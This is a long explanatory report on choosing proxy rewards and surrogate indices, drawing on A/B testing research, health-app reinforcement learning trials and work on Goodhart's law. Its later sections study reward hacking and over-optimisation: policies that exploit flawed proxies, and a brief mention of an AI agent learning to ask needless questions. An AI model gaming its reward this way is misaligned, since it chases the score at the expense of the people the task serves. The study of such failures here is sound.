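In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a short-term measure that normally goes with better long-term outcomes but makes the long-term outcome worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases engagement but reduces retention. One cause is a hidden factor that affects both the short-term measure and the outcome, which makes a surrogate index, the long-term outcome predicted from short-term measures, exaggerate long-term effects.

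Suppose the programme's index used mood alone. Each extra point of mood goes with 0.5 more points of wellbeing, but this might be mostly because cheerful people score well on both, and raising someone's mood by a point might add only 0.1 points to their wellbeing. Jokes that raise mood by 0.4 points would then have a predicted benefit of 0.2 points but a real benefit of 0.04. If the jokes also replaced an exercise worth 0.15 points, people would end up 0.11 points worse off.

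Adding a second measure, such as completed exercises, would reveal part of the harm. Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. People who click on an informative advert are more likely to buy the product, but a clickbait advert can raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Time spent on the seller's website helps distinguish the two kinds of advert.

A surrogate index can also give a wrong estimate if the treatment continues after the measurements stop. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that the usual index estimates the lasting effect of a short treatment, whereas most changes to an app are meant to be permanent. Their method forecasts the next period's measures under continued treatment, then uses those forecasts to predict the period after that. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with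 over a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods. The messaging programme would need a similar method, because an index based on week one leaves out the direct effects of five more weeks of messages.

### How often effects reverse in practice

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities concluded at a day-long workshop. Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published cases give an exaggerated impression because reversals are more interesting to read about. Reversals were more common in three areas: changes to content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing tests. Most of the public examples concern quality:

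| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from a random group's feed | After a month, most measures of activity were up | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a group without the change |
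| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

"Rare" describes reversals across all the tests these companies run, many of which change nothing that affects quality. A new reward for a recommender system changes which content people see, so its designers should expect a higher risk of reversal than these companies see overall.

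An effect's size changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest added notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The best-known evidence that short tests suffice comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, predicted each user's average over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. Across 1,098 arms, the decision to launch a change or not was the same about 95% of the time. Of the changes that the two-week index would have launched, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index found 65% of the changes that passed the two-month test. Those three percentages imply roughly the following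 results for every 1,000 arms:

| | Launch after two months | Don't launch after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after two weeks | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch after two weeks | 34 | 887 |

Most changes fail under either method, so a company that never launched anything would agree with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. The 95% figure is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and missing a third of the good changes is a real drawback. However, using the index would never have led Netflix to launch a change that proved significantly harmful after two months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed changes by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests would leave plenty of room for them.

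The Netflix index used only an early measurement of the target. The workshop's experts agreed that this simple approach is often hard to beat. For the messaging programme, it would mean giving people the wellbeing questionnaire after one week and using the result as the surrogate for wellbeing after six weeks.

In the job-training programme, early employment overstated the long-term effect by more than 80% but had the right sign. The experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, so the programme may not be a counterexample. An early version of the target works badly when the outcome happens infrequently, such as booking a holiday, or when a company can raise revenue now by driving away customers who would have paid later.

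### Using experiments as data points

The workshop's experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned by observing users. In a 21-month Pandora experiment on advertising, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The bias arose because people who use a service a lot now also tend to use it a lot later, for reasons such as having more free time.

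A biased index can still be useful for training a policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing whom to target in a marketing campaign, judged by revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. A policy trained on a surrogate index performed similarly to one trained on the actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

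We treat each experiment as one data point, consisting of its effect on the signal and its effect on the target. Randomisation prevents differences in people's free time or temperament from making the two true effects correlate. The correlation between true effects across experiments is called the latent correlation, and it is one of the two components of proxy quality.

But we have only estimates of those effects, and the errors in the two estimates tend to be correlated, as in the earlier example of an arm that got more cheerful people by chance. This *correlated measurement error* can make a poor signal look good.

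Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated experiments. The true effects on the signal and the target have a correlation of 0.2. The errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. If we set the variance of the true effects to 1, the covariance of the true effects is 0.2 and that of the errors is 1.4. A regression of one set of effects on the other divides the covariance by the variance of the effects on the signal:

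| | True effects | Estimates from whole experiments | Estimates compared across halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of signal and target | 0.2 | 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Variance of signal | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Slope | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.2 |

The slope of 0.53 is more than twice the true value. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding experiments of the same size doesn't correct this, because the estimate only gets closer to 0.53. Larger experiments would reduce the error, and with ten times as many people in each, the slope would be (0.2 + 0.14) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.28.

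The last column shows the effect of *experiment splitting*, the random division into halves that Provenzano used. Because no one is in both halves, the covariance between the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on the target in the other reflects only true effects. The covariance between the two halves' effects on the signal likewise gives the true variance of the signal. (An ordinary regression across the halves would still use a variance inflated by noise. It would give a slope of 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, which is too low.)

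Each half has fewer people, which makes the estimates noisier, so splitting works best with many experiments. Bibaut and colleagues use a jackknife, which wastes less data. It pairs each person's result with the effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment, so no one's random error is multiplied by itself.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to check for the problem by randomly reshuffling who was in which arm of past experiments, so that every true effect is zero. If the effects on two measures are still correlated across the reshuffled experiments, the correlation comes from shared error. In the simulated example, the slope would be 1.4 / 2 = 0.7.

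### Combining signals like investments

Designers who have estimated the latent correlations don't have to choose a single signal. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several into a *composite proxy*, a weighted average of the effects on each, and look for the weights that give the highest proxy quality. This is mathematically the same problem as choosing a portfolio of shares with the best return for its risk. A signal's covariance with the target corresponds to return, and its variance, including noise, corresponds to risk. A designer gains little from combining two signals that measure nearly the same thing, just as an investor gains little from buying two shares that rise and fall together.

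In the earlier example, ratings had a latent correlation of 0.5 with wellbeing and little noise, while completed exercises had a latent correlation of 0.8 and a lot of noise. Suppose the true effects on the two signals have equal variances and a correlation of 0.4, and their errors are independent. The best weights are then:

| | Weight on ratings | Weight on completed exercises | Quality of the composite | Quality of the better single signal |
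|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 73% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ten times the sample | 38% | 62% | 0.73 | 0.68 |

As the sample grows, the weight moves towards the noisier signal because its closer link with wellbeing becomes easier to detect.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on their 307 A/B tests of a recommender system, choosing the weights on some tests and evaluating them on others. The composite had a proxy quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric and 0.28 for an older composite whose weights did not depend on sample size. By their formula, the chance that the composite and the target move in the same direction is about 60%, compared with 58% for the best single metric. The composite was much better than that metric at avoiding contradictions. This was measured with a score that rises when a metric and the target both change significantly in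 the same direction and falls when they conflict. The composite scored 0.67, that single metric 0.22, and the older composite 0.61. Another single metric also scored 0.61, but it changed significantly in only 6% of tests, compared with 18% for the new composite.

Netflix has adopted a composite of this kind. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much its main metric would have gained under different rules for launching changes. The composite did better than the metric it replaced, and Netflix had since calculated it for 257 tests.

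### Blending a proxy with the target

Sometimes an experiment does measure the target, but too imprecisely to settle the matter. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging a change by

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the target)

where a is between 0 and 1. The better the proxy, the larger a should be, and the larger the experiment, the smaller. Chou calculated the weights for a set of 15 Netflix tests in which the proxy was clicks and the target was plays. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of arms and plays in only 25%. With fewer than about 2 million people per arm, the best rule used clicks alone. At 5 million, the typical size, it gave clicks a weight of 52% and plays 48%. At 25 million, plays had about 90% of the weight.

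Chou's simulations also show that when a company relies on the proxy alone, larger experiments make it more likely to launch a useless change, unless the proxy and the target are perfectly aligned. Suppose a change slightly raises clicks and has no effect on plays. A small test will probably miss the rise in clicks, but a very large one will almost certainly detect it, and the company will launch the change. Blending reduces this risk because the weight shifts to the target as the experiment grows.

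Even so, clicks alone gave better results than plays alone at every sample size in the Netflix data. This is a favourable case for a proxy because a click comes just before a play, whereas a rating is much further removed from a person's wellbeing six weeks later.

### When old experiments don't transfer

All of these methods assume that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested this assumption with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each of about 1,000 experimental results, they found the 50 past results with the most similar early effects. They then checked whether the link between early effects and effects on day 55 was the same among those 50 as among all the others. The link differed significantly in about 77% of cases.

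One solution is to forecast a new experiment's long-term effect using only past experiments that started out similarly. In a test that used earlier experiments to forecast later ones, this method was more accurate than predicting each arm's long-term outcome and subtracting. The test did not include a standard surrogate index because the individual-level data needed for that comparison were unavailable.

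Matching on early effects can't detect a change that works for a new reason. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company whose past tests show that changes that raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, and the early results could look just like those of a successful feature, but people have no new reason to stay. A policy trained on a signal may find such actions by itself, which is how reward hacking begins.

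The same thing could happen in the messaging programme. Past trials of planning and breathing exercises might show that ratings rise and fall with wellbeing. That would justify using ratings to choose between two more breathing exercises, but not once someone adds jokes to the list. Sigerson and colleagues also warn against applying an index learned from notification tests to ranking tests, and point out that an index can go out of date even within one kind of test.

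Past experiments are also a biased sample. Companies usually stop a test early if a change does obvious harm, and they save their longest tests for their most important changes. Past data therefore contain little evidence of how the effects of harmful changes develop over time, which designers most need to know if they are worried about a reversal.

A designer with a large stock of similar experiments can reasonably use it to choose a signal for another change of the same kind. Few organisations have such a stock, because learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-running experiments as the index has components. Checking an existing index is much easier, and the workshop's experts thought that even one or a few long experiments were often worth running to do so. If the programme adds a new kind of message, its designers could keep rewarding the old signal for now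 while giving the new messages to a random subset of participants and measuring their wellbeing after six weeks.

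## How have health programmes chosen a reward before learning began?

A new health programme seldom has hundreds of past experiments to draw on, and its designers get few chances to correct a mistake. Trella and colleagues call each design decision in a registered trial a "one-way door", because changing the algorithm halfway through jeopardises the trial's validity. Designers therefore have to choose a reward using small studies, simulations and their own judgement.

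### Randomising the same person every day

A *micro-randomised trial* randomly assigns what each person receives at every decision point, such as every morning for several weeks, instead of assigning them to an arm once. The messaging programme could randomly send either a planning exercise or a joke each day, then record the person's rating, their mood an hour later and whether they did an exercise. For each signal, the average difference between planning days and joke days estimates the short-term effect of the choice of message. If ratings are higher on joke days but people do an exercise less often, the designers know before any learning starts that rewarding ratings and rewarding exercise would train very different policies.

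Each person also rates both kinds of message, so differences in how generously people rate cancel out. If 100 participants rate all 42 messages, with the rating variances assumed earlier, the difference in average rating between the two kinds has a standard error of about 0.03 points, compared with 0.13 if each person gets only one kind throughout.

As before, when people receive a mixture of messages, researchers cannot tell which kind improved wellbeing. Yesterday's message may also still affect today's mood. The design works best when the target itself responds within hours, as toothbrushing does.

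A learning algorithm can run inside such a trial as long as it keeps some randomness in its choices. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the Oralytics toothbrushing app kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1 and recorded that probability each time, so that analysts could estimate the prompts' effects afterwards. The team also saved the raw sensor data, because the main analysis would use brushing quality, which differed slightly from the algorithm's reward.

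### Oralytics and the cost of a prompt

The Oralytics team at first used brushing time as the target because data on brushing quality were unreliable. Newer toothbrush sensors let Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, switch to brushing quality, a better target. They define it as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 seconds scores 110. The team still left out how evenly people brush different parts of the mouth, because those data were available for only about 82% of pilot sessions.

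Rewarding quality alone would have caused a problem. The team expected a prompt to help the next brushing session or do nothing, so a bandit would have little reason to hold one back. But people who get too many prompts may start to ignore them, which a bandit doesn't take into account. The team therefore subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the algorithm sent a prompt to someone who had recently had a lot of them. With the values they eventually planned to use, the cost in seconds of brushing was:

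| Share of recent occasions with a prompt | Recent brushing quality of 111 or less | Recent brushing quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Over 80% | 100 | 200 |

Both measures cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. A full reinforcement learning algorithm would send a prompt only if the immediate gain exceeded the loss in future brushing. The penalty for sending a prompt is a rough guess at that loss. A penalty of 100 seconds would rule out nearly all prompts, because few could improve a two-minute brushing session by that much.

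### Choosing the cost in a simulator

To choose the two costs, one for frequent prompts to good brushers and one for very frequent prompts to anyone, the team built a simulator:

1. They modelled how each of 13 people in an earlier study brushed, using 2,188 occasions. These people skipped brushing 48% of the time.
2. They made up the effect of a prompt for each person, because nobody in that study had received any. The effects varied between people but were never negative.
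3. They made simulated users tire of prompts. Someone who had received too many would respond less for at least a week, with the effect of a prompt falling to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous size, depending on the version of the simulator. A user who then got fewer prompts recovered fully.
4. For each pair of costs and each version, they simulated 100 trials with 72 users over 70 days.

They judged every pair by total brushing quality, without subtracting the cost. Judging by the reward would have favoured low costs simply because less is subtracted. They looked at the average user and at the user at the 25th percentile, who brushes better than only a quarter of the others. The second measure would show whether a reward had raised the average by helping people who already brush well.

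Setting both costs to zero gave the worst results on both measures in all three versions. The more quickly users tired, the higher the best costs tended to be. For the 25th percentile, the best cost for good brushers was zero, because users at that percentile rarely brushed well enough to incur it. The team picked 100 for both costs as a compromise.

The finding that some cost is better than none is weaker than it looks. Simulated users started to tire at exactly the thresholds that triggered the cost, and no version included users who never tired, so the design largely guaranteed that a cost would help. The simulations were more useful for showing how the best cost depends on how quickly people tire, but the earlier study had no data on how quickly they do.

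### What happened when Oralytics ran

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes it as a one-arm trial, in which everyone received the same programme. The trial therefore couldn't show whether people would have brushed better under a different reward.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, asked a narrower question, which was whether the algorithm had learned anything. They built a new simulator from the data of 72 participants, removed any benefit of a prompt in one particular situation, and reran the trial 500 times. If the real algorithm's estimates stood out from those runs, it had probably learned something real. They tested 16 situations and highlighted three:

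| Time | Recent brushing quality | Recent occasions with a prompt | Opened the app the day before | The algorithm's estimate | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

The estimates are for the reward, which includes the cost term, so a negative estimate doesn't prove that a prompt made anyone brush worse. The paper left the planned main analysis of brushing quality for later.

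Oralytics often prompted people after they had already brushed, a problem that the choice of reward couldn't have fixed. In a later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. The brushing came first in 47.6% of them. Oralytics had scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants reported at the start, and many participants didn't keep to those times.

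Late prompts make it harder to learn from any reward based on brushing. If a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing when it arrives in time and nothing when it is late, the average effect in these half-days is 5.2 seconds. The algorithm would need three to four times as much data to detect this effect as to detect a 10-second one.

In a follow-up trial, the system sends each prompt with a fixed probability of one half and learns only what time to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing on 59% of the occasions they brushed, compared with 49% for the times they had reported. Better timing should make the effect of prompts easier to detect, but it doesn't yet show that people brush better.

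### When nobody can measure the behaviour

Oralytics could at least measure its target twice a day, but the designers of LowSalt4Life 2, the app for people cutting down on salt, had no such measure. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* explains why the app's designers rejected the alternatives. Asking people what they had just chosen to eat would burden them, many wouldn't answer, and the answers might not match what they ate. Laboratory tests of sodium can't show the effect of one notification, and no sensor detects a low-salt choice.

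They therefore rewarded app use within 30 minutes of someone arriving at a shop or restaurant, which the phone detects from its location. People can use the app there to look up low-salt dishes and products. A shorter window would miss people who open the app after sitting down, and a longer one would count more app use unrelated to the meal.

The weakness is that a notification can make people open the app without changing what they eat. The first two months of the trial are micro-randomised, with an 80% chance of a notification at each arrival. This randomisation shows whether notifications lead people to open the app, but not whether people who open it choose less salty food.

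The rest of the trial can provide some evidence on that. After two months, a second random draw determines whether people who get notifications stay on the 80% rule or switch to the algorithm. If the algorithm's group opens the app more but eats just as much sodium, the designers will have good reason to doubt their reward. They plan to examine its suitability when the trial ends.

However, data are scarce. The team expected two to four arrivals per person each week, or about 26 in two months, and expected only about five of those to come without a notification, so the algorithm also learns from other participants.

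### Helpfulness ratings and link clicks

Kumar and colleagues had an easier measurement problem because they could ask people how helpful a text message was. Their system could also use clicks on links as a reward, but clicks would have been a poor way to decide whether to include a link, since a message without one can't get any clicks. People can rate messages with or without links.

They tested the algorithm with 50 people and in simulations before the main study. The simulations covered cases where two versions of a message were equally good, where one was better, and where the better version depended on the person's mood. With 100 simulated participants and a substantial difference between versions, a statistical test detected the difference 72% of the time when the bandit assigned the messages and 87% of the time when assignment was purely random. Bandits collect less data on the version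 that seems worse, which makes comparisons less certain. Assigning about half the messages at random in the main study remedied this.

These simulations tested how well the algorithm learned from ratings, but they couldn't test whether ratings were the right reward, because they modelled people's ratings and not their mental health.

In the real study, the average rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.76 when the bandit decided whether to include a link and 0.68 under random assignment. The bandit included links slightly more often, but that explains less than 0.01 of the gap. The rest could come from matching links to people's circumstances, or from chance. The study didn't compare people's mental health.

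### StayWell: rewarding daily mood

Two larger trials did measure a longer-term target, and three comparisons help to interpret their results. If randomly chosen messages work no better than no messages, the messages may be too weak for any reward to make much difference. If the algorithm doesn't earn more reward than random messages do, it has failed to learn. If it raises the reward but not the target, the most likely cause is the choice of reward.

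In Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, the algorithm's reward was a person's answer to the question "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?", which arrived three hours after a self-help message. The trial of this programme, StayWell, lasted 60 days and included 1,121 adults. One group received messages that the algorithm chose, one received random messages, and one received only the mood question. Average scores on standard questionnaires, where higher means worse, were:

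| Group | Depression, before | Depression, after | Anxiety, before | Anxiety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 11.52 | 8.38 | 10.56 | 7.62 |
| Random messages | 10.89 | 8.39 | 9.81 | 7.71 |
| Mood question only | 10.91 | 8.25 | 9.95 | 7.77 |

Symptoms fell in every group, with no statistically significant difference between groups. They fell slightly more in the algorithm's group, but that group started with worse scores and ended with almost the same scores as the others.

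The messages are one likely explanation. People who got random self-help messages improved no more than people who got none, so an algorithm may have had little to gain by choosing among them. But the messages could also have helped some people and harmed others, with no effect on average, and in that case good choices would matter. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that answering a daily question about mood may itself be helpful. Without a group that received neither messages nor questions, we can't separate that effect from the improvement that often happens with time.

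The algorithm may also be at fault. It learned about each person only from that person's own answers. People in its group answered 74% of the mood questions, or about 44 each over 60 days. The algorithm chose among 19 options (six kinds of message at three times of day, or no message), so it had little more than two ratings per option. It did not test each option separately, but 44 ratings is still very little data for a signal as noisy as mood.

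Mood could also have been the wrong reward, since a message that cheers someone up for an afternoon might not reduce their depression. The published results don't compare daily mood between the groups, though this would have required no extra data. We therefore can't tell whether the algorithm failed to improve mood or improved it without any lasting benefit.

In an exploratory analysis of people with milder depression, symptoms fell by 1.18 points more with the algorithm than with random messages. This was one of several subgroup comparisons the researchers made after seeing the main result, so a new trial is needed to confirm the difference.

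### PEARL: rewarding the next day's steps

The PEARL trial used a reward much closer to its target. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) wanted to increase Fitbit users' daily steps. The reward was the percentage change in a person's steps in the 24 hours after a message, compared with their usual count for that kind of day. The algorithm chose one of six message themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and whether to send the message in the morning or afternoon. Other groups received random messages, messages based on an initial survey, or no messages.

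The researchers enrolled 13,463 people and analysed the 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. The algorithm's group increased its daily steps by more than each of the others:

| Compared with | Extra steps a day, first month | Extra steps a day, second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 | 135 |

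The planned main analysis covered the second month and found no statistically significant difference between the algorithm and either random or survey-based messages. The algorithm did have a significant advantage over no messages, but that wasn't one of the main comparisons.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward may be at fault, because it counts only the immediate response and gives no credit for keeping people engaged. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't show that the benefit disappeared. The 95% interval for the 147 extra steps runs from about −15 to 309, which includes the first month's figure. There was also no clear sign in a separate model that the algorithm's advantage over no messages shrank from day to day.

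Copying the Oralytics reward wouldn't have helped either. PEARL's algorithm had to send exactly one message a day, so a penalty for each message would have reduced the reward of every option equally. To prevent fatigue, the designers would have to let the algorithm send nothing on some days, or reward it for choosing themes that people don't tire of.

Random messages added only 78 steps in the first month compared with no messages, and that difference could easily be chance. As in StayWell, the messages had little measurable effect on average, but here the algorithm did better than random choice, at least at first. It had several advantages over StayWell's algorithm. Fitbits record steps without anyone having to answer questions, the algorithm learned from thousands of people at once, and the reward measured the same behaviour as the target over a shorter period.

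PEARL also collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the algorithm could use as background information but not as a reward. Messages about people's ability to exercise had the highest approval, at 90%, and the algorithm sent more of these than random choice did. A thumbs-up reward might have favoured the same theme, although agreement on one theme is weak evidence of agreement on the other five.

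### Simulation or a live comparison?

Each of these trials either compared an algorithm with something simpler or studied a single algorithm. None randomised people between two rewards, so the only direct comparison of rewards was in the Oralytics simulator.

Simulated trials cost little to run, and they can detect differences between algorithms that a real trial would be too small to detect. After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues used their new simulator to compare an algorithm that learns from everyone's data with one that learns from each person's data separately. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared data and 69.4 without, a clear difference after 500 simulated trials. If people's averages had a standard deviation of 40 seconds, a real trial would need about 200,000 people per arm to detect it. But if the simulated users respond to prompts differently from real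 people, the result may not hold in practice, however many trials are simulated.

A simulator is most useful for choosing a reward when designers can measure the target but need the algorithm to learn well from limited data. Oralytics was such a case, because every candidate reward was brushing quality minus some penalty. To simulate StayWell, its designers would have had to assume how much an extra point of daily mood reduces depression two months later. Mood would have looked like an excellent or a useless reward depending on how strong a link they assumed, so they would have needed a live trial to test that assumption.

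Live trials also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as prompts that arrive after people have brushed. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that some Oralytics participants received blank prompt schedules early in the trial because one part of the software didn't wait long enough for another. If a fault like this affected one arm more than the other in a trial comparing two rewards, the team could easily mistake its effect for a difference between the rewards.

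The messaging programme's designers could use both methods. They could first simulate how well a policy learns from 4,000 ratings or 42,000 records of completed exercises, and discard any reward that is too noisy even under generous assumptions. A short micro-randomised trial would then let them replace some of the simulation's assumed message effects with measured ones. They would still need to compare the remaining rewards in live use, with wellbeing after six weeks as the outcome.

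## Why can a well-chosen reward fail once it is optimised?

Suppose the messaging programme's designers have found that ratings rise and fall with wellbeing. Training on ratings can still go wrong, because it favours highly rated messages whether they help people or are simply overrated. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

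The mildest form of the law follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an action's proxy score is the sum of its target value and an independent error, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If we select an action with a proxy score of 3, its target value and error add up to 3. Because they have the same distribution, each is 1.5 on average, so half of the apparent gain is expected to be error.

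If the variances differ, value and error share the score in proportion to them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

expected target value = proxy score × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

This is the same shrinkage that Zhu and colleagues applied to the measured gains of Ash's prompts. The expected value still rises with the proxy score, so with errors like these, optimising harder gains less than the proxy suggests but does no harm. Real errors can do more damage, either because a few are very large or because they favour a particular kind of action.

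### Rare, very large errors

Suppose one action in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because of a fault in the scoring software:

| Proxy score of the selected action | Expected target value, ordinary errors only | Expected target value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

Almost no ordinary action scores 7, so 96% of the actions with that score have large errors in it. A score of 7 is therefore very weak evidence of an action's value.

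Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If such errors are independent of the target and have a heavy enough tail compared with the target's, actions selected for ever-higher proxy scores are eventually no better on average than randomly chosen ones. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, the expected target value keeps rising, as long as the target has no upper limit.

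The usual penalty for changing a language model too much doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the reward. It relies on *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and new models assign to each answer. If an answer's reward is far too high, the new model can produce that answer slightly more often, which hardly changes the divergence but greatly raises the average reward.

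Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, though they warn that future rewards may differ. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also prevents this failure. A rating from 1 to 5 can't be wrong by more than 4 points, whereas a raw count of minutes or clicks can be wrong by thousands. The 180-second cap on brushing time in Oralytics limits the error in the same way.

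### Moving beyond the pilot's range

A limit on the reward doesn't help if the errors favour one kind of action, because the policy can choose that kind more often. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, which we adapt here to the messaging programme. In the pilot, 49% of messages are planning exercises, 49% are breathing exercises and 2% are jokes. Their benefits are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 0.6 times the benefit, plus 0.4 for jokes because they are entertaining, so the three types score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

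Across the pilot's messages, the proxy and the benefit have a correlation of 0.82, because jokes are too rare to lower it much. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each kind's share by exp(strength × proxy reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The strength is higher when the penalty is weaker:

| Strength of optimisation | Share of jokes | Average proxy reward | Average benefit |
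|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pilot) | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly replaces breathing exercises with planning exercises, and people benefit. Later it replaces planning exercises with jokes. The correlation of 0.82 was accurate for the mixture of messages it was measured on, but the final policy no longer sends that mixture. Pilot data are even less useful for predicting behaviour that never occurred in the pilot, which may include the needless questions that Cursor's agent learned to ask.

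### What a correlated proxy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) bases its definition of reward hacking on this loss of correlation. A proxy that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed was hackable in the paper's traffic simulator because the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

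They also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when something rare becomes common. In the example with jokes, a strength of 10 guarantees a gain of at least 0.37, and the real gain is 0.48. At a strength of 50, the lower limit is −1.9, which does not rule out a loss, and the real change is −1.7.

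If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved, but the theorem doesn't show that any policy will achieve this. Designers also need to know r, which means measuring the true reward under the base policy. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does.

The result suggests using χ² as the penalty in training, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. These are some of the true rewards in simulation, where higher is better (the first two columns are in thousands):

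| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | 9.2 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.9 |

In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions but eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels, so a penalty on actions alone largely misses the problem. For a language model that gives single answers, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which designers could find only by measuring the true reward at several strengths.

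### The over-optimisation experiments

*Over-optimisation* means training so hard on a proxy that the proxy score keeps rising while the target outcome stalls or falls. Measuring it precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

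One method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

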